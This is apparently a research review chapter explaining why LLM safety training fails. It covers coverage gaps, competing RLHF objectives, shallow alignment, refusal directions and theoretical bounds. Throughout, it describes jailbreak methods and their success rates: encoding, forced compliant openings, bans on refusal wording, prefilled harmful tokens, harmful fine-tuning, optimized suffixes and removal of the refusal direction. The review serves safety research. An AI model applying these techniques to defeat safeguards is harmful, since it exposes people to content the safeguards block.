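On average, failures were more common in categories with less training data. Under standard training, the categories that each make up less than 5% of the training prompts had almost twice the failure rate of the rest. They also make up 39% of the test prompts, a far larger share than in the training data. Individual categories don't always follow this pattern, though. The category with the least training data, sexual abuse of children, had no failures, while illegal activity, with more than a quarter of the data, had a failure rate above 20%.

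With the staged method, the rate of harmful answers fell by 22.2 points in the thinly covered categories, from 29.7% to 7.5%, and by 12.1 points elsewhere. Both falls are roughly three quarters in proportion, so the method did not favour thin coverage as such. Since both methods trained on the same pairs, how training uses the data must also affect how far refusal extends. An account based only on which prompts the data contains will miss this.

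The same study gives a real example like the misleading 1.45% in the invented one. The five training methods it compared scored within about three points of one another on held-out pairs from the safety dataset. The Qwen3 model trained with the best-scoring method scored 89.2% on those pairs but gave harmful answers to 36.4% of AdvBench requests. The Qwen3 model trained with the staged method scored 88.8% and gave harmful answers to 9.7%. A developer choosing between the two by held-out score would have picked the much less safe model.

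Safety classifiers outside a model can mislead developers in the same way. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026), a report on a competition entry, describes one that scored 0.834 on validation data resembling its training set and 0.448 on the competition's shifted test set.

### When the right answer is not fixed

Covariate shift assumes that P(y|x) stays the same, so that each request has one correct response. That is a reasonable approximation for a request to write malware, but much less so for many other requests. A question about lethal doses may deserve an answer when a hospital pharmacist asks it and a refusal when the user has just described a plan to poison someone. P(y|x) may still be fixed if x includes the whole conversation and the setting, but if x is only the question, the correct response depends on information outside x. Developers also revise their policies, which can change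 the correct response to the same text.

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, distinguishes covariate shift from concept shift, in which the right answers to the same inputs change. A model may then have to relearn the task from new examples. The two problems need different remedies, because training on a wider range of inputs under an outdated policy would only teach the model outdated answers to more of them.

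The labels in safety datasets can conflict even before anyone deploys a model. Kumar and colleagues built their dataset from two public collections, PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic's HH-RLHF. In the first, the preferred answer is only the safer of two, and 82.2% of the preferred answers were unsafe. In the second, the preference often reflects helpfulness, and 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe. An AI judge classified the answers, and it agreed with human annotators on 93% of a sample of 200 responses. The team kept only 11.8% of the original pairs. A model trained on both collections without filtering would learn from conflicting labeling rules, which could cause some failures that appear to come from a shift in inputs.

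Calling a new framing a disguise also assumes that the correct response stays the same. *Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026) examines whether models trained on questions containing general traps also become better at seeing through unfamiliar framings of harmful requests. Its mathematical analysis assumes that the new framing preserves the safety label of the original request. Base64 fits this assumption well, because decoding gives back the same words. A fictional framing fits it less well, because a developer could reasonably allow a scene in which a character picks a lock but not a lock-picking manual. The analysis then bounds the risk on a new framing according to how much it overlaps with the variation in the training questions. Where the overlap is low, the paper concludes only that the training data provides no guarantee.

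### Why the model's abilities survive the shift

The hypothesis needs two training distributions to explain why GPT-4 still understands requests encoded in Base64 but loses its tendency to refuse them. Covariate shift alone would predict failure in general on inputs outside the training data, so GPT-4 would have lost its understanding of Base64 too. Let p_pre(x) be the probability of an input in pretraining and p_safe(x) its probability in safety training. A coverage gap is a region where p_pre(x) is well above zero, p_safe(x) is at or near zero, and refusal does not extend to the inputs in that region.

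*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* describes the effect of broad training data similarly. Large models are robust to mild covariate shift because they were trained on so much text, but their performance can drop abruptly on a new language or highly specialized jargon.

Even with two distributions, covariate shift does not explain why obedience extends further than refusal into the gap between them. It also doesn't settle whether safe behaviour is a harder function to learn.

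Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Why Does Weak-OOD Help?*, put the two distributions into a formula for models that accept images. They turn each input into a list of numbers and define its distance from a dataset as the distance to the nearest example in it, where zero means the same direction and larger values mean less similar. For a harmful request written as text inside a slightly altered image, they propose

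dist(x, D_pre) ≤ dist(x, D_align)

The inequality means that the altered input is at least as close to the pretraining data as to the safety data. Zhou and colleagues call this a conceptual approximation and did not measure it. The condition is also weak. If the safety data were part of the pretraining data, it would hold for every possible input, including plain harmful requests that models refuse reliably, because the nearest pretraining example could be no further away than the nearest safety example. Zhou and colleagues also state a stronger condition, that altering the image increases the input's distance from the safety data more than its distance from the pretraining data.

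That condition leads to a prediction that a single distance from the safety data would not. A mild change should weaken refusal, but a severe one should also make the request unreadable, so attack success should rise and then fall. Zhou and colleagues write the success rate as a product:

A(s) = I(s) × [1 − r(s)] × q(s)

Here s is the strength of the change, I(s) is the probability that the model still understands the request, r(s) is the probability that it refuses a request it has understood, and q(s) is the probability that its answer, if it doesn't refuse, is harmful and on target. The team tested this with scrambled images. The attack success rate on GPT-4o was 47.5% with no scrambling, 60.5% with the mildest and 38.0% with the strongest. In a separate test on GPT-4o-mini, the refusal rate fell from 84.1% to 63.1% over the same range, while accuracy at judging the requests harmful fell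 only from 38.8% to 34.0%. That accuracy is a poor measure of understanding because it was low even without scrambling, but attack success rose and then fell on all three models the team tested for this pattern.

They add that refusal need only be less robust than understanding to explain their evidence, and that narrow safety data is one possible reason among several. Refusal may also depend on finer distinctions than understanding does. Their small trial of a remedy gives some support to the idea that the coverage of safety data matters. They retrained one open model on 500 harmful requests written inside images, each paired with a refusal, along with some harmless examples. Attack success for the matching kind of image fell from 48% to 2% in one version and from 60% to 4% in the other, so the model could evidently learn to refuse these inputs. On scrambled images, which neither version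 had seen in this training, attack success was still 30% to 32%.

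## The hypothesis of competing objectives

Many jailbreaks use ordinary English and state the harmful request openly, so unreadable or unfamiliar text can't explain them. Wei and colleagues explained them with a second hypothesis, competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe. These goals are usually compatible, but they conflict on some inputs, where a refusal would break an instruction or be very unlikely text. The model may then recognize the harm and still answer, because the other two goals outweigh safety.

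The cashier who checks ages would face a similar choice if her manager also docked her pay for every slow sale. She might see that a customer looks fifteen and sell him the beer anyway, and more practice at spotting unusual cans would not help.

### The objective behind InstructGPT

Wei and colleagues based their argument on InstructGPT, an OpenAI model whose training method they took to be the basis of GPT-4's. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the method. About 40 contractors wrote model answers to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them to produce a supervised model. The contractors also ranked alternative answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict those rankings. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the supervised model to make this quantity as large as possible:

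E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(z) ]

The first average runs over prompts x and the model's own replies y, and the second over passages z of pretraining text.

- r(x, y) is the reward model's score for the reply. The difference between two replies' scores is the log odds that a person would prefer one to the other.
- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives reply y, and π_SFT(y|x) is the supervised model's probability of the same reply. The average of the log ratio is the KL divergence, which measures how far the new model has moved from the supervised one. OpenAI added this penalty, with β = 0.02, to stop the model from exploiting errors in the reward model.
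- log π(z) measures how well the model still predicts pretraining text. OpenAI added it, with γ = 27.8, because reinforcement learning had made the model worse at reading comprehension, translation and other standard tests.

The formula has no separate term for safety, so safety can enter only through the reward. OpenAI told the contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when they ranked answers for training, and to do the opposite in the final evaluation. The model learned to do as users asked. When told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. The training that made it more obedient had made it worse on that input, which is a direct case of competing objectives.

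Later developers trained their models to refuse, so their rewards do favour safety, but the other two terms can still work against it. Wei and colleagues say the KL penalty keeps the model close to the base model, but in InstructGPT it kept the model close to the supervised version, which had already learned to be helpful. The difference matters because a developer can change what the penalty preserves by including refusals in the example answers.

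OpenAI's experiments show a trade-off between the terms. When the team raised β to protect the model's test scores, the reward fell considerably, and the scores on two reading tests never fully recovered. Using GPT-3 instead of the supervised model as the reference gave similar results.

### How the penalty can outweigh the reward

To illustrate the size of the effect, this invented example assumes that a reply either refuses a harmful request or answers it, that the reward model scores refusing 0.2 higher, and that β is 0.02, as in InstructGPT. The supervised model would refuse the plain request 20% of the time, but only once in a million times if the user also demanded an enthusiastic opening phrase, because a refusal so rarely follows enthusiasm. The example leaves out the pretraining term.

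| | Plain request | With the opening phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model's chance of refusing | 20% | 0.0001% |
| Reward advantage of refusing | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Penalty for always refusing | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Penalty for always answering | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Net advantage of refusing | 0.17 | −0.08 |
| Refusal rate that maximizes the objective | 99.98% | 2.2% |

The penalty for always refusing is 0.02 times the logarithm of one over the supervised model's chance of refusing. For the opening phrase it is 0.02 × 13.8, or 0.28, which is more than the 0.20 that refusing earns. The last row follows from setting the derivative of the objective to zero. If q is the supervised model's chance of refusing, p the trained model's and Δ the reward advantage, the best p satisfies

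p / (1 − p) = q / (1 − q) × exp(Δ / β)

The example works only because the reward advantage is small. A gap of 0.2 means that people prefer the refusal about 55% of the time. If they preferred it 75% of the time, the gap would be 1.1, and the penalty would outweigh it only if the supervised model's chance of refusing were below roughly one in 10²⁴. With InstructGPT's settings, the KL penalty can therefore outweigh a weak preference for safety but hardly a strong one. The conflict seems more likely to arise inside the reward. People who value both safety and obedience to harmless instructions will disagree about a reply that can satisfy only one of them, and their disagreement produces the small gaps that the penalty can outweigh.

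The pretraining term can impose a larger penalty, but only on ordinary text. Suppose that training raised the probability of a sudden refusal after a cheerful offer of help from 0.1% to 20% in a passage of such text. The log probability of the normal continuation would fall by 0.22. Multiplying by γ gives a loss of 6.2, about 30 times the reward advantage in the example. But few passages contain such an offer, and a model can avoid the loss by refusing in this way only in conversations with users, which a large model should be able to tell apart from web pages.

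### Opening phrases and forbidden refusals

Wei and colleagues tested the hypothesis with ablations, experiments that change one ingredient of a method to see whether it matters. They sent their 32 curated requests with an instruction to begin the answer with a particular phrase, and again with an instruction to begin with a neutral greeting. They also sent the requests with rules that excluded the usual wording of a refusal, and with the same rules inverted. The table shows the share of unsafe answers.

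| Form of the request | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3% | 0% |
| Demand for a compliant opening phrase | 22% | 0% |
| Demand for a neutral opening phrase | 6% | 0% |
| Rules that exclude the usual refusal wording | 25% | 16% |
| The same rules, inverted | 0% | 0% |

Wei and colleagues think that the model writes the opening phrase because its training penalized it for refusing harmless instructions, and that it then continues with an answer because refusals almost never follow such a phrase in pretraining text. The rules against refusal wording work mainly because the model follows instructions, which makes it less likely to use the words that usually begin a refusal. Once it has started to answer, its training to predict text makes it more likely to continue than to reverse abruptly.

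The ablations are the study's best evidence for competing objectives, because the controls are nearly as unusual as the attacks. Safety data probably contains few harmful requests accompanied by a list of rules about wording, whether those rules discourage refusal or encourage it. If unfamiliarity were enough to defeat refusal, the inverted rules should have worked too, but they worked on none of the 32 requests. The inverted rules are an imperfect control, though, because they encourage the model to apologize, which makes refusal easier than a neutral set of rules would.

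The evidence on the opening phrase is weaker than the evidence on the rules. GPT-4 gave seven unsafe answers with the compliant phrase and two with the neutral one. If the phrases were equally effective and the replies independent, a gap at least that large would occur about 15% of the time, compared with about 0.5% for the gap between eight and zero for the rules. Claude never gave an unsafe answer after a demand for an opening phrase, so a model can have this conflict and still answer safely. The requests were in plain English, so the models probably recognized the harm, but Wei and colleagues did not ask them to judge it.

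### Why scale might leave the conflict in place

Wei and colleagues argue that this failure probably comes from the training objective, not from the amount of data or the size of the model. As long as training rewards a model for following instructions and predicting text as well as for being safe, some inputs will make it sacrifice safety for the other two goals, however large it is. They note that the same kinds of attack worked on GPT-3 and GPT-4, even if the exact wording had to change.

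Newer training methods keep much of this structure. Peláez-González and colleagues explain that direct preference optimization, which tunes a model on preferences without a separate reward model, solves a mathematically equivalent problem. A smaller weight on the penalty would weaken the pull towards the earlier model, but would also make it easier for the model being trained to exploit errors in the rewards.

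The 2023 results suggest that newer models can get better at resolving the conflict. When the user demanded a writing style that the models' refusals normally lack, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unsafe answers to 69% of requests, compared with 22% for GPT-4 and 25% for Claude. The models' safety training also differed, so size may not explain the improvement, but the trend is the reverse of the one for encoded text, where newer models did worse.

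Peláez-González and colleagues locate the conflict in the preference data. Some answers are both helpful and harmful, and a model that learns from ratings of both qualities has to balance them. They describe the best available balances as a Pareto front, the set of models that cannot become safer without becoming less helpful. A developer with unlimited data could reach the front but would still have to choose a balance between safety and helpfulness.

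That choice is unavoidable only to the extent that the model can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Researchers distinguish discriminability, which is how well a model tells the two kinds of request apart, from response bias, which is its general inclination to refuse. For example, a model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones has about the same discriminability as one that refuses 97% and 15%, but the second is more cautious. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports that system prompts, the developer's standing instructions at the start of a conversation, mainly affect response bias. The prompts it lists include several versions of a rule that higher-priority instructions take precedence. Telling a model to be careful may therefore move it along the front but not past it.

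### Safety in the pretraining data

If the conflict comes from adding safety to a model that has already learned to predict all kinds of text, one remedy is to change what it learns to predict. Wei and colleagues suggested that developers might have to include human values from the start instead of pretraining a model and then fine-tuning it. Researchers have since tried this on small models.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on web text that they had scored for harmfulness. They rewrote moderately harmful passages to explain the dangers, and turned the worst passages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses, then into articles about ethics. They also inserted a warning tag into harmful text, and when generating text the model avoided continuations that were likely to produce the tag. Before any fine-tuning, the attack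 success rate was 44% for the standard model and 11% for the safety-pretrained model.

After ordinary safety tuning, both kinds of model had rates close to zero. The difference returned when the team fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems unrelated to safety. The table shows the rates after that fine-tuning as the team added each ingredient to the pretraining data.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
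|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, with articles about ethics | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning tags used in training and at use | 8.4% |

Removing harmful text made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues think that a model that has never seen such text doesn't learn how to respond to it. When they added the warning tags only during fine-tuning, the rate was about 30%. These figures show that safety learned in pretraining survives further training better than safety added only in fine-tuning. The test requests didn't set another goal against safety, so the figures don't show how the models handle inputs that do.

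*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested that more directly by supplying the first words of a compliant reply and letting the model continue. This is stronger than demanding an opening phrase, because the model cannot decline to write it. The model from *Safety Pretraining* refused almost all direct requests but was easy to defeat this way.

Li and colleagues explored the reason by training a small model on an invented medical world, which let them control every fact it saw. The model learned which compounds cause which outcomes, and the harmful requests asked which compound would cause a given injury. When the researchers removed from the training data every statement that directly answered such a question, attacks that supplied the start of the reply still succeeded 30.6% of the time, because the model could infer the answers from statements about side effects. Removing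 all mention of injuries brought the rate close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. A developer who relies on filtering would therefore face the trade-off between safety and ability in pretraining instead of in fine-tuning.

Their alternative was to insert a short safety verdict after about every hundred words of pretraining text. If the passage was unsafe, a marker after the verdict ended the text. In ordinary web text, a harmful passage most likely continues with more of the same, but in this corpus the verdict and end marker follow it, so a model that predicts the text well also stops when it should. The two objectives then favour the same continuation, which is close to what Wei and colleagues had in mind. In the medical world, the attack success rate fell to 7.6% and accuracy on harmless questions was 75.0%.

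The method also helped a model of 1.7 billion parameters trained on real web text. It identified 91.2% of unsafe replies, compared with 80.4% for a model that had learned to give verdicts only after pretraining. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to the much wider range of contexts seen in pretraining, so the result could also support mismatched generalization. The protection also depended on the developer controlling any later fine-tuning. When users could fine-tune on harmful examples and run the model as they liked, the rate rose from 7.0% to 79.5%.

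Introducing safety data during pretraining need not reduce a model's abilities much. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when safety data entered a 600-billion-token run. Models given this data from the start averaged 37.2% on seven ability tests, and models trained only on safe text averaged 36.1%. Earlier safety data also slightly reduced refusals of harmless requests in normal use. With ordinary sampling, the safest models right after pretraining were those that first saw the safety data 20% or 60% of the way through, although models that start at the beginning see more of it. All these models are far smaller than commercial ones, and they scored low on the ability tests, so they had little ability to lose.

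### Explicit priorities among instructions

Developers can also keep the competing goals and teach the model which to prioritize. Many do this with an instruction hierarchy, a rule that the developer's system prompt outranks the user and that the user outranks text from websites or other tools. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) treats a jailbreak as a user's attempt to override a higher-ranked instruction to be safe. On this view, the model may comply with a user's demand for an opening phrase unless it conflicts with the safety policy, in which case the model should ignore it.

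OpenAI researchers proposed the first training method of this kind in 2024. They generated synthetic conflicts among three levels of instruction and trained GPT-3.5 to follow the highest. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the idea to five levels and gives more weight to violations of the top ones. It reports that this method resolves conflicts correctly more often than standard preference tuning and adds far fewer refusals of harmless requests. The need to limit those refusals suggests that priority training can itself make models refuse too much.

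Models don't always follow the trained rules. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes evaluations in which commercial models failed to prioritize system instructions over user requests, and it argues that a model can give the user's request too much weight internally. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) suggests that one reason is that earlier methods taught models to map each conflict directly to a response. It proposes that models should instead reason explicitly about which instruction has priority.

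### Is an unresolved conflict a gap in the data?

A supporter of mismatched generalization can object that a model fails to resolve a conflict only because its training didn't teach it how. The models Wei and colleagues tested had probably been trained on few harmful requests that also demanded an opening phrase, though Claude, which resisted that demand completely, may have been trained on more.

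Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, provide the best evidence for the objection. They noticed that the hierarchy training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA contained no conflicts between two goals, only conflicts that involve a constraint. Fine-tuning two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-12B-it, on conflicts between goals made them follow the hierarchy significantly better on a wide range of realistic tasks that were not in the training. Adding these examples to the existing sets also helped, so their absence had evidently left a weakness.

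In the numerical example, repeating the request with the opening phrase a thousand times in training would leave the best refusal rate at 2.2%, because the formula for that rate doesn't depend on how often the request appears. But adding example refusals until the supervised model refused 1% of the time would raise the best rate to 99.6%, and doubling the reward advantage to 0.4 instead would raise it to 99.8%. Wei and colleagues are therefore right that more data of the same kind can't remove the conflict, but data that shows the model which goal should take priority can change the best refusal rate.

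Even so, the hypothesis of competing objectives predicts, as coverage alone does not, which of the many inputs missing from the safety data will be dangerous. They are the ones where refusing conflicts with the model's other training goals, and the inverted rules fit that prediction. The hypothesis also predicts a trade-off between safety and following instructions. Suppose new examples taught a model to resist every demand that conflicts with safety. If the model still obeyed the same demands in harmless requests, the conflict would have been only a gap in the data. If it began to refuse harmless requests that resemble the new examples, developers would still have to choose between the two goals.

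## Other explanations of why safety training fails

Wei and colleagues explain jailbreaks by what the safety data covers and by which training goal prevails when goals conflict. Much of the later research has studied what safety training changes inside a model, which neither hypothesis describes. Some of the resulting explanations compete with the two hypotheses, while others describe the same failures in more detail.

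### Safety training that stops after a few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. They call this shallow safety alignment. On the 330 harmful requests in HEx-PHI, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model opened 96.7% with "I am unable". After such an opening, a model can complete the refusal just by predicting likely text, because people who write that they can't help rarely go on to help.

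To check this, the researchers took the base versions of both models, which have had no safety training, and started their replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". The rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. A model can therefore look safe after learning little more than how to begin a refusal. The trained models seem to have learned mainly this. Qi and colleagues found that the probabilities the trained and base versions gave to each token of a harmful answer differed most over the first few tokens.

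One explanation is that the training data rarely shows a model stopping partway through a harmful answer, because people who write example answers don't write half a harmful answer and then a refusal. Reinforcement learning doesn't fill this gap. It scores only what the model itself produces, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never starts a harmful answer, so training has nothing to penalize. The probability of a whole harmful answer is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. Training can push the first factor, and so the product, close to zero while leaving the second near one. The model would then still be likely to complete the harmful answer if given its first token.

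When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat completed it for 42.1% of requests. With 40 tokens the rate was 57.0%, so most of the effect came from the first five. Similarly, six small fine-tuning updates on harmful examples raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and they changed the model's probabilities most at the start of the reply.

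Qi and colleagues then wrote the missing kind of example, in which a reply starts out harmful but switches to a refusal. They fine-tuned the Llama model on 256 of these examples alongside ordinary requests. The table gives the attack success rates before and after fine-tuning.

| Type of input | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
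| Plain request, sampled under many settings (HEx-PHI) | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Computer-generated suffix after the request (HEx-PHI) | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Computer-generated suffix after the request (AdvBench) | 65.6% | 19.0% |

The model lost little general ability. An automatic judge preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% before.

More recent work suggests that how far into a reply safety training reaches depends on the training method. Kumar and colleagues, whose staged training cut harmful answers by about three quarters, measured how strongly each method suppressed the tokens of unsafe replies. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, suppression averaged 3.3 under standard preference training and 9.0 under the staged method. A model may also detect harm deep into a reply without acting on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that harmful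 and harmless replies become easier to tell apart inside the model as the reply gets longer. The difference is clear only when the researchers insert the markers that normally open the assistant's turn. It is much less clear in the text the model is writing.

Shallow alignment explains better than either hypothesis why a few fine-tuning steps can undo months of safety work. It also fits the Base64 experiment, since an encoded reply can't open with a familiar English refusal. But it doesn't explain why a model often fails to begin with a refusal when it gets a harmful request in Swahili, even though nobody has interfered with the opening of its reply.

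### Separate signals for harm and refusal

As a model reads, it turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates that list at every layer. A direction is a particular pattern across those numbers, and researchers can measure how strongly the activations match it. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found a single direction in each that controlled refusal. Removing it stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, with little change in its other abilities, and adding more of it made the model refuse harmless requests too. They also found that computer-generated suffixes, which are added to prompts to prevent refusal, work by weakening this direction's signal as it passes through the model.

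If refusal depends on one narrow signal, the model will answer any input that fails to trigger that signal, whatever the reason. This would explain why safety training can fail on many unrelated kinds of input while the model's other skills stay intact.

The single direction now looks like a simplification. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarizes work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including replies to ambiguous questions and to tasks the model can't perform. Most pairs of directions had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. Yet strengthening any one of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in nearly the same way. Removing the safety direction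 ended most safety refusals, but the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the questions it should decline for other reasons. The 2024 result therefore largely holds for safety refusals.

A harmful request might not trigger a model's refusal signal because the model didn't recognize the harm, or because recognizing it didn't lead to refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to distinguish these causes in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They read the activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole input, after the markers that start the model's turn. At the end of the request, activations for harmful requests that the model went on to answer resembled those for harmful requests it refused. By the end of the input, they resembled those for harmless requests it answered. In Llama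 2, the harm and refusal directions were almost unrelated, with a similarity of about 0.1.

Their best evidence comes from a test in which "No" meant that a request was harmless. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Strengthening the harm signal on harmless requests moved the answers towards "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal signal left them at "No". The harm signal therefore changes the model's judgement of the request, while the refusal signal mostly makes it say no.

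Jailbreaks that reworded a request to be persuasive sometimes lowered the harm signal so far that the model treated the request as harmless. Those that used meaningless suffixes or elaborate templates mostly weakened the refusal signal, and the harm signal often stayed high. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on up to 400 harmful answers, the models accepted new harmful requests, but the harm signal barely changed.

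Zhao and colleagues then built a detector from the harm signal alone. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the detector flagged, counting only requests the model had answered.

| Type of request | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a computer-generated suffix | 100.0% | 91.0% | 100.0% |
| Inside a template | 100.0% | 100.0% | 53.5% |
| Reworded to persuade | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |
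| Plain harmful request | 93.9% | 59.3% | 54.6% |

On Llama 3 and Qwen2, the detector missed more than 40% of the plain harmful requests the models had answered. A simple detector can miss a signal that is there, but these results don't support the idea that models always recognize harm and answer anyway.

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) asked the same question about a likely coverage gap. They tested three open models in 23 languages, grouped by share of the Common Crawl web archive as a stand-in for pretraining data. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with more than 1% of the archive, such as French and Japanese, but 43.9% in languages with less than 0.1%, such as Yoruba and Khmer. The models refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in that second group, so they weren't rejecting text merely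 because it was unfamiliar.

The team's harm direction, taken from the ten best-covered languages, also worked in the others. In most languages, it ranked a harmful request above a harmless one more than 85% of the time. This fits the claim in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) that the direction controlling refusal carries over between languages. But harmful requests in the rarest languages scored lower on average, so fewer reached the level at which the models refuse. Strengthening the harm signal restored many refusals, though the models still answered some requests.

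Aziz and colleagues then reset the cut-off for each language using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples, and adjusted the signal accordingly while the model wrote. The gap between refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose from about 34 points to 54.5 without retraining. The title of their study overstates the evidence, since lower scores are themselves a weaker representation of harm. But the result does show that a model can still represent a request as harmful despite a coverage gap.

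These studies locate the failure inside the model more precisely than either hypothesis does, but they explain much less about how training produced it. Thin training data is still the obvious candidate for why the harm signal is weaker in Yoruba than in French.

### Harmful knowledge that stays in the model

Safety training may also fail because it leaves dangerous knowledge in place and only makes the model less likely to reveal it. *Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) turns this idea into a mathematical theory. It splits each prompt into a concept, which is the subject matter, and a query, which is the wording that asks about it. In the paper's example, the concept is "tutorial on making a cake", and the query might be "Tell me how to". A jailbreak keeps the concept and changes the query. The theory treats the model's output as a probability distribution over whole answers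 instead of single tokens.

The theory rests on these assumptions:

- The concept alone determines which answers are possible, and the query changes only how likely each one is.
- The model gives sensible answers even to wordings that never occurred in its training data.
- Safety training doesn't eliminate the harmful answers, although it may make them very unlikely.
- By rewording a request, an attacker can move the model's output distribution by at most a distance ε.

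Su and colleagues first prove that a model which predicts its pretraining text well will reproduce harmful material from that text. They then turn to the model after safety training. A model counts as jailbroken if its harmful answers have a total probability of at least p. The threshold should be tiny, because an attacker can simply ask about 1/p times. Let n be the number of possible answers and H the number of harmful ones. The probability that the attacker succeeds is at least

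1 − γ × [1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1))], where a ≈ (H − 1 − (n − 1)p) / √((n − 1)p(1 − p))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The part in square brackets is roughly the share of all possible output distributions that are safe and beyond the attacker's reach. γ is the greatest density that safety training gives the model in that region, relative to an even spread.

In an invented case with 1,001 possible answers, a threshold of 1% and γ = 1, the bound is 50% if 11 answers are harmful and the attacker can't reword anything (a = 0). If rewording can move the output by 0.05, the bound rises to 94%. With 21 harmful answers, it exceeds 99.9% even without rewording. Real harmful answers are long texts that a model can phrase in countless ways, while developers can write only a limited number of safe replies, so Su and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks are unavoidable.

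The conclusion depends heavily on γ, though. In the 94% case, the safe region covers about 5.7% of the space. If training put the model entirely inside it, γ would be at least 17.5 and the bound would fall to zero. The theorem therefore implies that jailbreaks are unavoidable unless safety training is extremely concentrated, but it doesn't establish how concentrated real training is. The third assumption also builds in part of the result, though it has some experimental support. Qi and colleagues sampled Llama-2-7B-Chat's replies under many settings and got harmful answers to more than half of the plain HEx-PHI requests.

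Su and colleagues blame the KL penalty. The supervised model still gives harmful answers some probability, so the penalty preserves them. Their modified objective, E-RLHF, changes the comparison for harmful prompts:

E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_SFT(·|x_s) )

Here x is the harmful prompt, and x_s is the same prompt preceded by a sentence asking for a reply that follows community guidelines and ethical standards. The penalty now pulls the model towards the supervised model's answers to x_s. Harmless prompts are unchanged. In the earlier formula for the best refusal rate, this amounts to raising q, the supervised model's chance of refusing, without the need to collect new refusals.

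The team tested a version of this for direct preference optimization on 11 kinds of input, including plain requests. Compared with standard training, the modification lowered the average attack success rate from 42.0% to 37.0% on the HarmBench collection and from 28.4% to 20.9% on 100 AdvBench requests. On a test of general helpfulness, the model with standard training scored 6.8 and the modified model scored 6.6, both above the starting model's 6.3. Safety got worse when the team added the safety sentence to harmless prompts as well. These are modest gains on a weakly protected model, which still answered 23.5% of the plain HarmBench requests.

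The theory explains well how quickly safety can disappear, since six small updates could hardly have taught Llama 2 the dangerous knowledge it then displayed. It explains much less about which rewordings succeed. For example, it can describe the gap between GPT-4's results on look-alike symbols and on Base64 only as a difference in distance. Su and colleagues also note that they treat each concept as either harmful or not, although harm depends on culture, law and context, and that they don't model long conversations.

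### Fragility around well-covered inputs

Image classifiers can mislabel a picture after changes to its pixels that a person would not notice. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples and measure an attacker's strength by how much the pixels change. Su and colleagues note that text has no similarly natural measure, because any change to a prompt is visible. Still, a language model may likewise behave well on its training data and badly on very similar inputs.

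Peláez-González and colleagues propose this lack of robustness as a separate cause of jailbreaks, in addition to the two hypotheses. They say it occurs in parts of the harmful domain where the safety data includes some examples, but too few to make refusal stable.

The clearest example is a harmful request in plain English, of a kind that safety training covers, followed by a meaningless string that a computer has optimized to get an answer. These suffixes succeeded on 53.0% of HarmBench requests against Su and colleagues' standard model and on 47.5% against the model trained with E-RLHF. Deeper alignment, applied to Llama 2, reduced the success rate more than E-RLHF did, but the attacks still succeeded 18% to 19% of the time.

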